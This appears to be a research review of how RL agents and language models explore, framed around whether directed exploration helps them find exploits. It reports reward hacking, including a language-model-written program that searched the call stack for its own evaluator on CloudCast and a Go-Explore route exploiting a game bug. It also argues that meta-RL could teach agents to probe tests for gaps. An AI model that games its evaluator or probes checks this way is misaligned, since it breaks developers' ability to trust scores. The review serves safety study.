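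Burda and colleagues conclude that the exploration bonus handles the consequences of short-term decisions but not plans that require coordinated choices over a long time. To finish the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the agent must save two keys for the last two doors, which means passing up the immediate reward for opening easier ones. The agents found this strategy only rarely, by accident. The method would probably also miss exploits that require such long-term planning.

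Baker and colleagues also tried novelty bonuses in the hide-and-seek arena. Agents moved themselves and the boxes most when the bonus counted only box positions. They moved much less when it covered everything they could observe, and only slightly more than that with random network distillation. The researchers measured movement rather than exploits, so the comparison doesn't show whether novelty-seeking agents would have discovered box-riding sooner.

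### Go-Explore

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) argued in *Go-Explore* that novelty bonuses tend to fail in two ways. The first, which they call detachment, happens because visiting a place uses up its bonus. An agent that leaves one half-explored maze for another may later have no incentive to go back and no memory of the way. The second, derailment, happens because agents mix random moves into their learned behavior, and these moves knock them off the long, exact route to a promising place.

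Go-Explore deals with both by keeping an archive of states, and it repeats four steps.

1. Choose a state from the archive, favouring those that seem promising, for example because the program has rarely visited them.
2. Return to that state without exploring on the way, by restoring a saved copy of the game.
3. Take random actions for 100 frames, with a 95% chance at each frame of repeating the previous action.
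4. Add any new states to the archive, along with the route to each. If the program has reached an old state with a higher score, or with the same score by a shorter route, replace the old record.

The program treats two screens as the same state if they look identical once it has shrunk them to 11-by-8 greyscale images.

Suppose a game has ten stages and a burst of random actions has a 1 in 100 chance of getting through any one of them. A program that must pass all ten in a row from the start succeeds, on average, once in 10^20 attempts. A program that always resumes from the furthest state it has reached needs an average of 100 bursts per stage, or 1,000 in total. If it chose evenly among all its stored states, it would still need only about 5,500. The phase of Go-Explore that resumes from stored states also takes random actions, and it uses no neural network. *Adaptive Stress Testing without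 Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (2020), which uses the algorithm to find failures in other systems, describes this phase as essentially a biased random tree search.

Ecoffet and colleagues ran this search 100 times on Montezuma's Revenge, and 57 runs completed the first level. In 51 of those, the highest-scoring route exploited a little-known bug called the treasure room curse. The treasure room is the last in the level, and the game normally moves the player on after a short time. But a particular sequence of actions lets the player stay indefinitely, while gems worth 1,000 points each keep appearing.

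This case fits the claim about directed exploration better than the other classic cases. The flaw lies at the end of a level in which players must make hundreds of precise moves between rewards. Standard algorithms without a novelty bonus had failed to finish that level, and one of the best with a bonus had finished it in 10% of runs. Directed search brought the program to a place that other methods rarely reached. The program had no way to detect that something was a bug, but once it was there, random actions and a rule that kept the higher-scoring route were enough to find the flaw.

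Ecoffet and colleagues removed every route that used the bug before training neural networks to match or beat the best remaining routes, so the networks did not learn the exploit. They could remove these routes because they had noticed the bug. Their exploration method depends on restoring saved states, which is easy in a simulator but impossible on a live computer system that belongs to someone else.

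### Capability without better exploration

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt varied how capable their agents were in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They built nine flawed proxy rewards across four environments, trained agents on each proxy and scored them on the true reward. Some proxies gave the wrong weight to a legitimate concern, such as limiting acceleration in a traffic system to reduce emissions. Others used the wrong measure for the right concept, or applied the measure to only part of the environment. In some cases, the agents' behaviour changed suddenly as the network's capacity grew, which the researchers call a phase transition.

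A network's capacity is separate from how well it explores. A larger network can carry out a more intricate policy and may learn more from the same experience, even if it tries new actions as randomly as a small one. If larger networks do worse on the true reward, they may be better at exploiting a flaw that small networks also reach. Go-Explore's search phase found a hard-to-reach bug without using a network.

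### Language models as mutators

In recent search programs, a language model does the work that random mutation did in GenProg. The harness shows the model some earlier solutions, asks it for a better one, scores the result and adds it to the collection. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from 2025, belongs to this family. Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, compared 15 such harnesses on five tasks. One task, CloudCast, asks for an algorithm that moves data between cloud providers cheaply, and scores it as

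$$\frac{1}{1 + \text{cost in dollars}}$$

The best genuine algorithms scored about 0.01, a cost of $99. Reading the results by hand, the researchers noticed that some programs were cheating, typically scoring above 0.015, a cost of less than $66. One of these programs, written by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, searched the call stack, the list of functions running at that moment, for functions associated with labels such as "eval" and "runner". It then tried to use those functions to score possible answers and pick the best. The researchers discarded CloudCast results above 0.015 and did not report how many there were. This cut-off would have missed any hack that raised the score only slightly.

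As in the GenProg case with the deleted files, the candidate program ran where it could reach its own evaluator. The two systems probably found their hacks differently. Random edits would almost never produce code that searches a call stack for an evaluator, whereas a language model may have learned in training that such functions exist and what they are usually called. The model could also have built on earlier solutions from the run. The published code doesn't reveal which of these happened, so the case shows that language-model search can produce a sophisticated hack, but not that directed exploration was responsible.

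Sakarvadia and colleagues tested whether more varied search gives better results. The harnesses tend to produce increasingly similar programs as a run goes on, so the researchers tried rejecting new programs that were too much like existing ones. On CloudCast, this raised average diversity from 0.127 to 0.142, on a scale where 0 means all the programs are alike, but the average best score stayed at about 0.0098. Across the five tasks, more variety did not reliably help. The researchers don't report whether the more varied searches produced more hacks or fewer.

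### What collections of cases leave out

Lehman and colleagues collected their cases by writing to mailing lists for digital evolution researchers. They received 90 submissions and chose a set of "greatest hits". They say researchers usually treat such incidents as a nuisance, fix the bug and leave the incident out of the published paper. Many exploits therefore go unrecorded, as do nearly all the runs in which a program searched a flawed environment and found no exploit. The published cases are also likely to be more surprising than typical ones.

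Without a record of failed searches, we can't calculate how often each method succeeds, and the mix of methods in a collection of exploits gives little evidence about which is more likely to find a flaw. Suppose researchers run 1,000 projects with undirected search, of which 2% find an exploit, and 20 projects with directed search, of which 30% do. A complete collection would then contain 20 undirected cases and 6 directed ones, even though directed search was fifteen times as likely to succeed. Undirected search is common among the classic cases, so directed search isn't necessary for finding exploits, but it could still make finding them more likely.

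The rate of 51 in 57 for the treasure room curse covers only runs that completed the level, and there is no matching rate for undirected search. A fair comparison would use the same game and flaw and vary only the exploration method. Q*bert would be a good candidate. Chrabaszcz and colleagues point to work from 2017 that added a reward for novel behaviour to an evolution strategy, so an experimenter could run the game many times with and without that reward and count how many runs find the bug.

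## Agents trained to explore: meta-reinforcement learning

Novelty bonuses and Go-Explore's archive are exploration rules that people wrote. In meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL), an agent trains on many tasks and learns its own rule for exploring unfamiliar ones. This is closer to the ability in the risk claim, because after training the agent needs no bonus or saved game states.

### How RL² works

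*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Jane Wang and colleagues, 2016) proposed nearly the same method in the same month. An ordinary, slow reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the weights of a recurrent network, which has a memory that it updates at every step. The trained network then acts as a second, faster learning algorithm.

Duan and colleagues define a trial as a series of episodes on one task, such as two attempts at the same maze. At each step, the network receives the current state (or the part of it the agent can observe), its own last action, the reward that followed, and a flag showing whether the episode has ended. It combines these with its memory and outputs a probability for each action. The memory carries over between episodes in a trial and resets when a new trial begins on a new task.

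The outer training loop adjusts the weights θ to earn as much as possible over whole trials. Leaving out discounting, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\Big[\sum_{n=1}^{N} R(\tau_n)\Big]$$

where τ_n is the *n*-th episode of a trial and *R* is the total reward in it. The formula has no term for novelty or information. But an agent that doesn't know where a maze's target is can take the short route in the second episode only if it found the target in the first and remembers where it was. Weight changes that make the network search, remember and reuse what it found therefore raise the total. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as an implicit need to explore the task as fast as possible.

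After training, the weights can stay fixed because all further learning happens in the memory. According to *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the network ideally mimics the Bayes-optimal policy, which would earn the most reward on average given how common each kind of task is.

The network trained by Duan and colleagues explored well on small problems. On bandits with ten machines and 100 pulls, it earned 83.5 on average, against 82.4 for an upper-confidence-bound rule and 49.9 for random choice. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, it earned 438.9, well below the 463.7 for the Gittins index, which is provably optimal for bandits that never end. When the researchers trained the same network to copy the Gittins choices, it did as well as the index, so it could represent a better exploration strategy than reinforcement learning had found. In small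 mazes, successful runs took 52 steps on average in the first episode and 39 in the second, although the agent sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again.

The reward input weakens Turner's objection about what updates can strengthen, because an RL² agent can change its behaviour without an update. If an unfamiliar action happens to raise the score in one episode, the network can repeat it in the next, so it could reuse a reward hack after a single accidental success. It would lose the hack when the trial ended and its memory was reset. The agent uses reward as a guide to the task, as Cohen's reply assumed, but it needn't value reward for its own sake.

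### Why exploration often fails to appear

Suppose a trial has three episodes. An agent that explores in the first earns 0, then uses what it found to earn 1 in each of the other two. An agent that sticks to a safe, familiar option earns 0.5 every time. If each episode counts for *g* times as much as the one before it, the totals are

$$\text{explore: } g + g^2 \qquad\qquad \text{exploit: } 0.5\,(1 + g + g^2)$$

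Exploring is worth more than the safe option only if *g* + *g*² is greater than 1, which requires *g* to be above about 0.618. At *g* = 0.9, exploring is worth 1.71 and the safe option about 1.36. At *g* = 0.5, exploring is worth 0.75 and the safe option 0.875, so training will teach the agent not to explore, even if it could have become good at exploring.

A high discount factor isn't enough either. The agent must also reliably use what it finds, and a network at the start of training acts more or less at random. It may stumble on the better option and then fail to choose it again. Suppose it gets the reward of 1 only a fraction *p* of the time and otherwise gets nothing. Even with no discounting, exploring then returns 2*p* on average, compared with 1.5 for the safe option, so exploring is better only when *p* is above 75%. Until then, training reinforces the safe option, and an agent that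 always takes the safe option gets no practice at using discoveries.

Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, identified this trap and showed that RL² falls into it on a very simple bandit problem. One machine always paid 0.5. The others paid 0 on average, but the best of them paid more than 0.5. Over 100 pulls, four of five trained RL² networks pulled only the safe machine and earned 50. The average over all five was 56.1, less than half of what the upper-confidence-bound rule earned. When the researchers cut the safe machine's payment to zero, RL² explored properly and reached a high total, even though the other machines paid no more than before.

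The same thing happened in a set of mazes with three reward locations, each with a 30% chance of being worth +1 and otherwise worth −1. The agent could see the locations but not their values. RL² agents learned to spin in place, which avoided all three locations and earned a reward of 0.

### Taking the cost out of exploring

An earlier remedy changes only how training counts rewards. Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, tested RL² in Krazy World, a grid where the meaning of the tile colours and the effect of the controls can change from task to task. The agents consistently found one goal square and then stopped exploring. The researchers' variant, E-RL², sets aside some episodes of each trial for exploration. The network still receives the rewards in those episodes, but the weight update counts them as zero.

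In the three-episode example, this removes the safe option's head start. Exploring now earns *g* + *g*² and the safe option earns half of that, so exploring is better at any discount factor above zero. The agent still has to use its discoveries more than half the time, which is easier than 75% but not guaranteed. E-RL² reached the best final score in Krazy World. In a second experiment, it solved many of the 20-by-20 mazes, while RL² succeeded only occasionally.

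First-Explore, Norman and Clune's proposed remedy, goes further and trains two policies. The exploit policy learns from episodes in which it matches or beats the best result so far. The explore policy learns from episodes after which the exploit policy does better than before, regardless of what the exploring episode earned. The researchers combine the two only after training, by testing how many episodes of exploration to run before switching. On the bandit with the safe machine, the combination earned 127.7, more than the upper-confidence-bound rule (116.8) and Thompson sampling (123.3). First-Explore averaged 0.47 in the mazes where RL² spun on the spot, where at most 0.64 was possible.

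Norman and Clune acknowledge that the credit rule is short-sighted. An exploring episode gets credit only if the next exploit episode improves, so a finding that only makes a later discovery possible gets none. An agent trained this way would have difficulty learning to look for an exploit that depends on several such findings in a row. Norman and Clune suggest crediting exploration with the rewards of all later exploit episodes.

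Norman and Clune warn that the explore policy does not avoid negative rewards, so penalising an unsafe action barely affects it. Their example is a robot chef that tries a new recipe in someone's home and makes mistakes that endanger people, despite the penalties. E-RL² has the same problem in its exploration episodes, because setting rewards to zero also removes the penalties. Designers who rely on penalties would need to apply them while the agent is learning to explore, too. Norman and Clune propose this, and think the result could be safer than ordinary reinforcement learning because the agent would start each new task already inclined to avoid dangerous actions.

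### AdA

The most impressive result outside language models comes from DeepMind. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) used a version of RL² to train an agent called AdA in a simulated 3D world with over 10^40 possible tasks. Many tasks have hidden rules. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both vanish and a new object appear. The wrong combination can use up objects the agent needs, so it has to experiment with some care. During training, AdA had one to six attempts at each task and kept its memory between attempts, which lasted 10 to 40 seconds each. An automatic curriculum picked tasks at the edge of its ability.

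Given more attempts, AdA improved on over 80% of 1,000 tasks it had not trained on. On 30 tasks designed by hand, it improved about as fast as human players, although the humans complained of lag. Bauer and colleagues describe its early attempts as hypothesis-driven exploration. On one task, it tried different pairs of objects until it found the solution or reached a dead end, and on later attempts it went for the right pair more efficiently. Judged by its behaviour, AdA was doing directed exploration, with fixed weights and without a hand-written rule for it.

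AdA may have avoided this problem because its tasks didn't require it to give up reward to explore. Learning to explore didn't worsen its first attempts, which were as good as those of an agent trained only on single attempts. Norman and Clune point out that AdA always maximised its reward in the current episode, and suspect that it depends on environments where exploring doesn't reduce that reward. For example, an agent that earns nothing until it discovers the right combination loses little by trying one.

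### LaMer

Language models with no special training often explore badly, as Krishnamurthy and colleagues found on bandits. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, applied the RL² idea to a small language model, Qwen3-4B, and named the method LaMer. A trial consists of up to three episodes from the same starting position and stops at the first success. The credit for an action at step *t* of episode *n* is

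$$G_t^{(n)} = R_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} g^{\,m-n} R_0^{(m)}$$

where the first term is the reward still to come in this episode, the sum adds the rewards of later episodes, and *g* is the discount between episodes, normally 0.6. An action that fails now can still earn credit if it helps the model succeed on the next attempt.

Text in the model's context replaces the recurrent network's memory. After a failed episode, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt, which are added to its context along with the record of the episode. Training also reinforces the reflections according to the reward in the next episode. The weights stay fixed within a trial, so the model learns from one episode to the next by writing reflections.

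Jiang and colleagues compared LaMer with several standard algorithms, the strongest of which was GiGPO, a relative of GRPO. Each method used 24 episodes per update, which LaMer grouped into eight trials of three and the others ran independently. LaMer took about twice as long to train because the episodes in a trial have to run one after another. The tests were Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets; MineSweeper; and Webshop, a simulated online shop where the model must find a product that fits a description. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

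| | Sokoban | MineSweeper | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO, first attempt | 41.6 | 52.0 | 73.4 |
| GiGPO, within three attempts | 44.1 | 55.1 | 75.2 |
| LaMer, first attempt | 42.4 | 44.1 | 67.8 |
| LaMer, within three attempts | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |

Over three attempts, LaMer's lead is about 12 points on Sokoban, 19 on MineSweeper and 14 on Webshop. (The paper's abstract swaps the last two figures.) LaMer did worse on the first attempt in MineSweeper and Webshop, but its later gains outweigh this under its own objective. With *g* at 0.6, a second-attempt success counts for 0.6 and a third-attempt success for 0.36. Ignoring the discount within episodes, this weighting gives LaMer 0.60 on MineSweeper and GiGPO 0.54.

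It is unclear whether LaMer's gain in Sokoban came from exploration. The player sees the whole board, so the gain must come from learning why a plan failed rather than from uncovering hidden state. Most of it seems to come from the reflections. With only the record of past episodes in the context, LaMer solved 34.8% of Sokoban tasks, fewer than GiGPO. With only the reflections, it solved 56.4%. Reflection was of little use without training. The original Qwen3-4B solved about 12% of tasks within three attempts when asked to reflect, and about 13% when not.

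LaMer gained most on MineSweeper, which does have hidden state. But the mines stay in the same places between attempts, so a model that hits one can avoid it next time. Some of the rise from 44% to 74% may therefore come from remembering accidents rather than deliberately searching for information. The weaker first attempts are consistent with the model giving up early success to learn more, but they could also appear if training had just put less weight on the first attempt. The discount results suggest real exploration. MineSweeper did best with *g* at about 0.9, whereas Sokoban and Webshop did best at about 0.6, and hidden mines should make sacrificing early attempts more likely to help later ones.

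Jiang and colleagues also measured how varied the models' action sequences were, which they take as a sign of exploration. The untrained model's sequences varied most, GiGPO's least, and LaMer's fell in between. But random clicking would have scored highest, so the measure can't distinguish directed from undirected search.

### PAPRIKA and the 2026 methods

Models can also learn to explore by training on selected examples. In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built ten groups of text tasks that reward good information-gathering, including twenty questions, Wordle, Battleship, a murder mystery and a bandit. Their method, PAPRIKA, has a model attempt each task many times at a high temperature. It then pairs the attempt that succeeded in the fewest turns with a randomly chosen worse one and trains the model to prefer the first. The sampling is undirected,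 but the selection favours directed search, because in a game like twenty questions the quickest successes tend to have the most informative questions (or the luckiest guesses). Since generating attempts takes a lot of compute, Tajwar and colleagues also use an upper-confidence-bound rule to choose which group of tasks the model practises next.

Several methods from 2026 build on learning across episodes:

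- *MAGE* (2026) trains a model over a series of games against the same opponent and rewards only the final one. In the three-episode example this makes exploring worth 1 and the safe option 0.5.
- *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) applies the idea to models that search for information. One of its motives is that independent attempts in parallel may all produce the same wrong answer.
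- *Meta-TTL* (2026) puts the learning in a second model, which reads the record of past episodes and rewrites the first model's instructions. These instructions are the only thing that carries over to the next episode, so a person could read everything the agent has kept. "Bounded exploration" is one of the strategies that appear in them.

### Transfer to new tasks, and to flaws

Learned exploration clearly transfers to new examples of a familiar kind, such as a maze with a different layout. It also still helps when tasks are somewhat harder than in training. With more boxes or mines, LaMer outperformed the model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning by about 10 points on the hardest Sokoban setting and 5 on the hardest MineSweeper setting. Its MineSweeper lead was 19 points at the training difficulty.

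The evidence is weaker for new kinds of task. Jiang and colleagues trained models on four types of household chore in ALFWorld, a text simulator, and tested them on two others. Models trained with LaMer solved 81% of the tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58% for models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. On tasks that involved placing two objects, the figures were 50% and 36%. However, the new chores closely resemble the old ones, which included heating objects and placing single objects. The LaMer models also led by 22 percentage points on cleaning, one of the training chores, so part of their lead on the new chores may come from being better at the simulator in general.

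Tajwar and colleagues make the broadest claim, that training on some groups of tasks improves performance on unseen groups. But all ten groups are short text games with a clear goal and at most 21 turns. AdA's transfer also had limits. It failed a task that humans could solve, which required using one object as a tool to move another and hardly ever came up in its training. Finding a vulnerability in real software differs more from the tasks in any of these training sets than that task differed from AdA's training tasks.

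Most of these agents could also restart from the same position after a failure. The skill they learned is therefore likely to matter most where an agent can retry against the same checker, as a coding agent does when it reruns tests. It should help less on a live system, where a failed attempt may lock an account or alert the owner.

The papers on RL², E-RL², First-Explore, AdA and LaMer don't test whether meta-reinforcement learning makes agents better at finding exploits. They score agents on the intended tasks, and none reports planting a flaw to see which agents find it. LaMer would suit such a test well because its agent and the comparison models all started from Qwen3-4B and trained on the same number of attempts.

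PAPRIKA comes closest to addressing the question because it includes a precaution against reward hacking. In some of its games, another language model plays the environment and can wrongly declare success. Tajwar and colleagues therefore had a separate judge, either a model or a program, remove failed attempts that the environment had marked as successful. Without this filter, training could have reinforced whatever behavior had produced the false successes.

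Meta-RL could make that problem worse than ordinary training. Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of coding tasks whose tests all have different flaws. Ordinary reinforcement learning would reinforce particular hacks, many of them useless on the next task. Meta-RL would also reinforce actions early in a trial that lead to a higher score later, which here could include probing the tests to find out what they fail to check.

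## Language models on bandit problems

LaMer and PAPRIKA train models to explore. The simplest test of how well a language model explores without such training is the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines, or arms, with unknown payouts. In each round the player pulls one arm and sees only what that arm pays. The player's choices don't change the machines, so there are no traps to avoid or long routes to plan. To learn whether a neglected arm is better, the player has to give up a pull on the arm that currently looks best.

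### The 2024 experiments

Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave this problem to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. In the main version, the best of five arms pays 1 point with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, and each of the other four pays with probability 0.4. Five either-or choices produced 32 prompt designs:

- The arms are buttons to press or adverts to show.
- The wording is neutral or hints at the need to balance exploration and exploitation.
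- The history is a raw list of past rounds or a summary giving each arm's number of pulls and average reward.
- The model names one arm or gives a probability for each.
- The model answers at once or reasons in writing first.

Most runs lasted 100 rounds, with 10 or 20 repeats, and a few checks went up to 500 rounds or 40 repeats. GPT-4 was expensive, so the researchers tested it with only ten combinations of prompt and temperature in the main experiment.

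Reward is a poor measure of exploration over 100 rounds. The best arm earns 60 points on average and any other arm 40, but luck alone typically shifts a run's total by about 5. GPT-4 with the most basic prompt had a higher median reward than Thompson sampling, although half of its runs had abandoned the best arm. The researchers therefore measured two kinds of failure directly. A run has a suffix failure at round *t* if the player never chooses the best arm from that round to the end. In a uniform-like failure, the player keeps choosing all the arms about equally often instead of concentrating on the better ones. The researchers measured this by multiplying the least-used arm's share of rounds by the number of arms, so that 1 means perfectly even play.

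The table gives results over 100 rounds, with suffix failures counted from the halfway point. The GPT-4 rows rest on ten runs each.

| Player | Suffix failures | Evenness | Rounds on the arm with the best record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.28 | 62% |
| Upper-confidence-bound rule | 2% | 0.18 | 76% |
| Greedy | 48% | 0.05 | 100% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 0.03 | 52% |
| Basic prompt, temperature 1 | 40% | 0.04 | 46% |
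| Basic prompt with written reasoning | 50% | 0.09 | 78% |
| Basic prompt with summary | 60% | 0.07 | 99% |
| Basic prompt with hint | 70% | 0.05 | 59% |
| Basic prompt, asked for probabilities | 0% | 0.41 | 45% |
| Hint, summary and written reasoning | 0% | 0.33 | 69% |

In a longer test of the basic prompt, with 20 runs of 500 rounds, suffix failures rose above 60% and the reward fell well below that of the standard algorithms. Raising the temperature barely helped. Asking the model for probabilities removed suffix failures but produced uniform-like failures.

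Only the combination in the last row avoided both, and its success depended on small details of the prompt. GPT-4 often did not reason before answering when the request to do so appeared only at the start of the prompt, so the researchers repeated it at the end. Without that reminder, the same prompt had suffix failures in three runs out of ten. They then ran the successful prompt 40 times for 200 rounds and found one suffix failure, compared with five when they replaced the summary with the raw list. Five failures in 40 runs would be unlikely if the true rate were 2%, the rate for the upper-confidence-bound rule. The difference between five and one is weaker evidence that the summary helps, because a gap that large would arise about one time in five even if the summary made no difference.

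### Why a greedy player fails

The greedy player in the table pulls each arm once and from then on always pulls the arm with the highest average. Suppose the best arm's first pull pays nothing, which has probability 0.4, and at least one of the other four pays 1, which has probability 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 0.87. The best arm's average is now 0. The arm that paid has an average above 0, and later losses can shrink that average but never bring it down to 0. The greedy player therefore never returns to the best arm, and this happens in

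$$0.4 \times (1 - 0.6^4) \approx 35\%$$

of runs. The simulated rate is higher, at 48%, because the best arm can also pay at first and then lose its lead in a bad streak. Extra trial pulls at the start help only slowly. Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite a proof that the chance of failure falls no faster than one divided by the square root of the number of trial pulls per arm. The upper-confidence-bound rule recovers from the same bad luck, because its bonus for rarely pulled arms sends it back to the best one.

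GPT-4 was almost perfectly greedy when it had the summary but neither the hint nor written reasoning. With the basic prompt, it chose the arm with the best record in only about half the rounds, yet it abandoned the best arm just as often, so greedy play is not the whole explanation. On an easier bandit, with four arms and success rates of 0.75 and 0.25, GPT-4 did well with most prompts while playing almost greedily. The calculation above gives about 14% for that version, so a good score on an easy bandit is weak evidence of exploration.

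### Misreading the results

A player can also miss the best arm by misjudging the results it already has. Harris and Slivkins (2025) isolated this problem in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* by giving models a finished record with the same number of pulls for every arm and asking which arm had the highest average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often got it wrong, and they tended to do worse with longer records and closer averages. GPT-5-mini answered correctly every time.

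The task requires no exploration, so GPT-5-mini's perfect score is not evidence that it would explore. The result does raise the possibility that arithmetic errors caused some of GPT-4's failures with the raw list in the 2024 study. Arithmetic can't explain all of them, since GPT-4 still had suffix failures in six out of ten runs when it was given the averages.

A different experiment shows a model working out that it should explore and then not doing so. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, told Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, to write out the upper-confidence-bound rule, calculate each arm's score and act on the result. The calculation picked the right arm 87% of the time. In those cases the model then chose that arm only 21% of the time. In 58% it chose the highest-scoring arm among those it had already tried. (The paper's introduction puts this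 figure at 64%.)

The same pattern appeared when the models played freely. With ten arms and 50 rounds, the 9B and 27B versions of Gemma 2 tried 65% of the arms on average when they reasoned in writing, and the 2B version tried 40%. Without written reasoning, all three tried about 25%. They tried few new arms after the first ten rounds. The 2B model also tended to copy the most frequent action in its history, regardless of the reward, while the 27B model mostly didn't.

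### What training repairs

Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller models by reinforcement learning on their own written reasoning, with the bandit's payouts as reward. After 30,000 updates, the 2B model's coverage, the share of arms it tried, was 12 percentage points higher, and it lost less reward. Coverage had dropped at 10,000 updates before recovering, so stopping the experiment then would have shown the opposite effect. Adding a novelty bonus of 1 for each arm tried for the first time raised coverage from about 50% to 70%. Training on examples of the upper-confidence-bound rule made the 2B model perform roughly as well as the rule itself.

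The researchers also found that Gemma 2 27B, with no additional training, came close to the upper-confidence-bound rule when every arm was tried once at the start. Its main weakness in these games was therefore collecting evidence. But fifty rounds is a short test, and the greedy player described above also tries every arm once.

*When Greedy Wins* (2025) found less encouraging results in later rounds. Language models trained on bandits lost less reward than they did before training, but had more suffix failures over 300 rounds. The number of times the model chose the best arm followed roughly a bell curve across runs before training, but afterward the model chose that arm either almost always or very rarely in each run.

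A player can score higher on average and still have more suffix failures, because settling on an early leader often works. On the five-armed bandit from 2024, a player that picks each arm equally often gives up 0.16 points per round on average and never has a suffix failure. A player that settles on the best arm in half its runs and on a worse one in the rest gives up only 0.1, but has suffix failures in half its runs. Training that rewards the total score can therefore favour settling early. Norman and Clune found a similar problem with RL².

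### How people explore

The horizon task, from *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma* (Wilson, Geana and colleagues, 2014), is a psychological test that separates directed exploration from random choice. People chose between two slot machines and had either one free choice or six. With only one choice left, they couldn't use what they learned from it, so choosing the less familiar machine more often when they had six choices is a sign of directed exploration.

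The players first make a few choices that the experimenter dictates. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex*, which uses the same task, explains how these choices separate the two strategies. In some games, players see one result from one machine and three from the other. If they choose the less-sampled machine more often when they have six choices, they are seeking information. In other games, they see two results from each machine, so neither offers more information. Choosing the machine with the lower average more often in the longer game is a sign of random exploration. Without the dictated choices, players would mostly have sampled the machine they liked, so the machine they knew better would usually also be the one that had paid more.

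Wilson and colleagues found that people did more directed and random exploration in longer games. *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) confirmed both effects in pooled data from 1,392 participants. People therefore explore more when they will have more chances to use what they learn. Counting suffix failures can't show whether an agent makes this adjustment.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, compared people and models more directly by fitting the same formula to their choices. It gives the probability of choosing arm *k* as

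$$P(k) \propto \exp\{\beta\,[\,Q_k + \varphi S_k + \rho I_k\,]\}$$

where *Q* is the arm's estimated payout, *S* is the uncertainty about that estimate, and *I* is 1 if the player chose the same arm last time and 0 otherwise. A large φ means directed exploration, a small β means random exploration, and ρ measures the pull of habit. Values matched to the human data in the harder of their two tasks have β at about 0.17 and φ at about 0.88. Suppose two arms look equally good, the player chose neither last time, and one estimate is more uncertain by 5 points. A person with those values is about twice as likely to pick the less certain arm.

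On a simple task with two arms and ten rounds, asking models to think before answering increased directed exploration and reduced randomness. OpenAI's o3-mini, set to think at length, showed more directed exploration than the human players, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rose towards the human level. The harder task had four arms whose payouts drifted over 300 rounds, so an arm that was poor early on could later become the best. Longer thinking still helped on this task, but the models stayed well below people. Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 had a negative φ even when prompted to reason, meaning they tended to avoid the arms they knew least about.

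The formula comes from research on people. Zhang and colleagues treat the fitted values as descriptions of behaviour, not as claims about how a model decides. They checked the formula on standard algorithms, and fitting it to the upper-confidence-bound rule correctly produced a large φ.

### Newer models, and the names of the arms

Few published bandit experiments use current reasoning models. Each run needs one query per round, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues made about 50,000 queries to GPT-4 to test a handful of prompts. Harris and Slivkins tested GPT-5 models on finished game records rather than having them play whole games.

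*Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) did have models play, but on a much easier problem with three arms. In the simplest version, each arm gave a fixed reward of 75, 50 or 25, so one pull of each was enough to find the best. The researchers varied only the names of the arms and scored each player from 0, for always choosing the best arm, to 1, for always choosing the worst. When the names were random strings, Qwen3-32B scored 0.16 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite 0.15, compared with 0.15 for the upper-confidence-bound rule.

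This did not hold when the arms had misleading names. With the worst arm called "Highest" and the best called "Lowest", Qwen3-32B scored 0.79 and Gemini 0.27. In a version about recommending clothes, OLMo 3.1 32B scored 1.00, meaning it chose the worst arm every time. When the names were accurate, Qwen3-32B scored 0.00 by choosing "Highest" from the start, so a test using only accurate names would have shown perfect play without any exploration.

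Qwen3-32B and OLMo were also much more likely to try another arm after a negative payout than after a positive one, even though the sign gives no information about what the other arms pay. Warning the models about misleading names and instructing them to explore made them try more arms, so their limited exploration was partly a matter of propensity. Austin and colleagues ran each main condition only ten times and say that firm statistical conclusions would require more runs.

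If this carries over to real work, a model that earns a positive score with an ordinary solution may not look for ways to score higher, including exploiting a flaw in the test. Names may also steer the model towards or away from a flaw before it has any evidence.

### What bandits leave out

Researchers usually remove prior knowledge from the task to isolate exploration, but a model in practical use can draw on that knowledge to narrow the search. Harris and Slivkins tested this separately by having models suggest a few candidates from a very large set of actions. An upper-confidence-bound algorithm then chose among the candidates for 1,000 rounds. Given 1,682 films, Mistral-7B picked ten that earned an average score of 735, compared with 570 for ten random films.

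In another task, GPT-4o suggested titles for research papers from their abstracts. Suggestions scored higher the closer their meaning was to the real title's. Across six subject areas, a single suggestion scored between 0.63 and 0.81, and five suggestions scored between 0.68 and 0.83. Most of the success therefore came from a good first guess. The model saw no rewards before making its suggestions, so the scores reflect useful prior knowledge rather than directed exploration.

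Bandits also have no meaningful states. Every arm is available in every round and no pull adds a new one, whereas the exploit ten steps deep requires an agent to work through a sequence and remember where it went wrong. A noisy bandit is hard because the agent must average many uncertain results, but many software flaws give the same result every time, so finding one once is enough. Poor play on a bandit is therefore weak evidence that a model would miss such a flaw.

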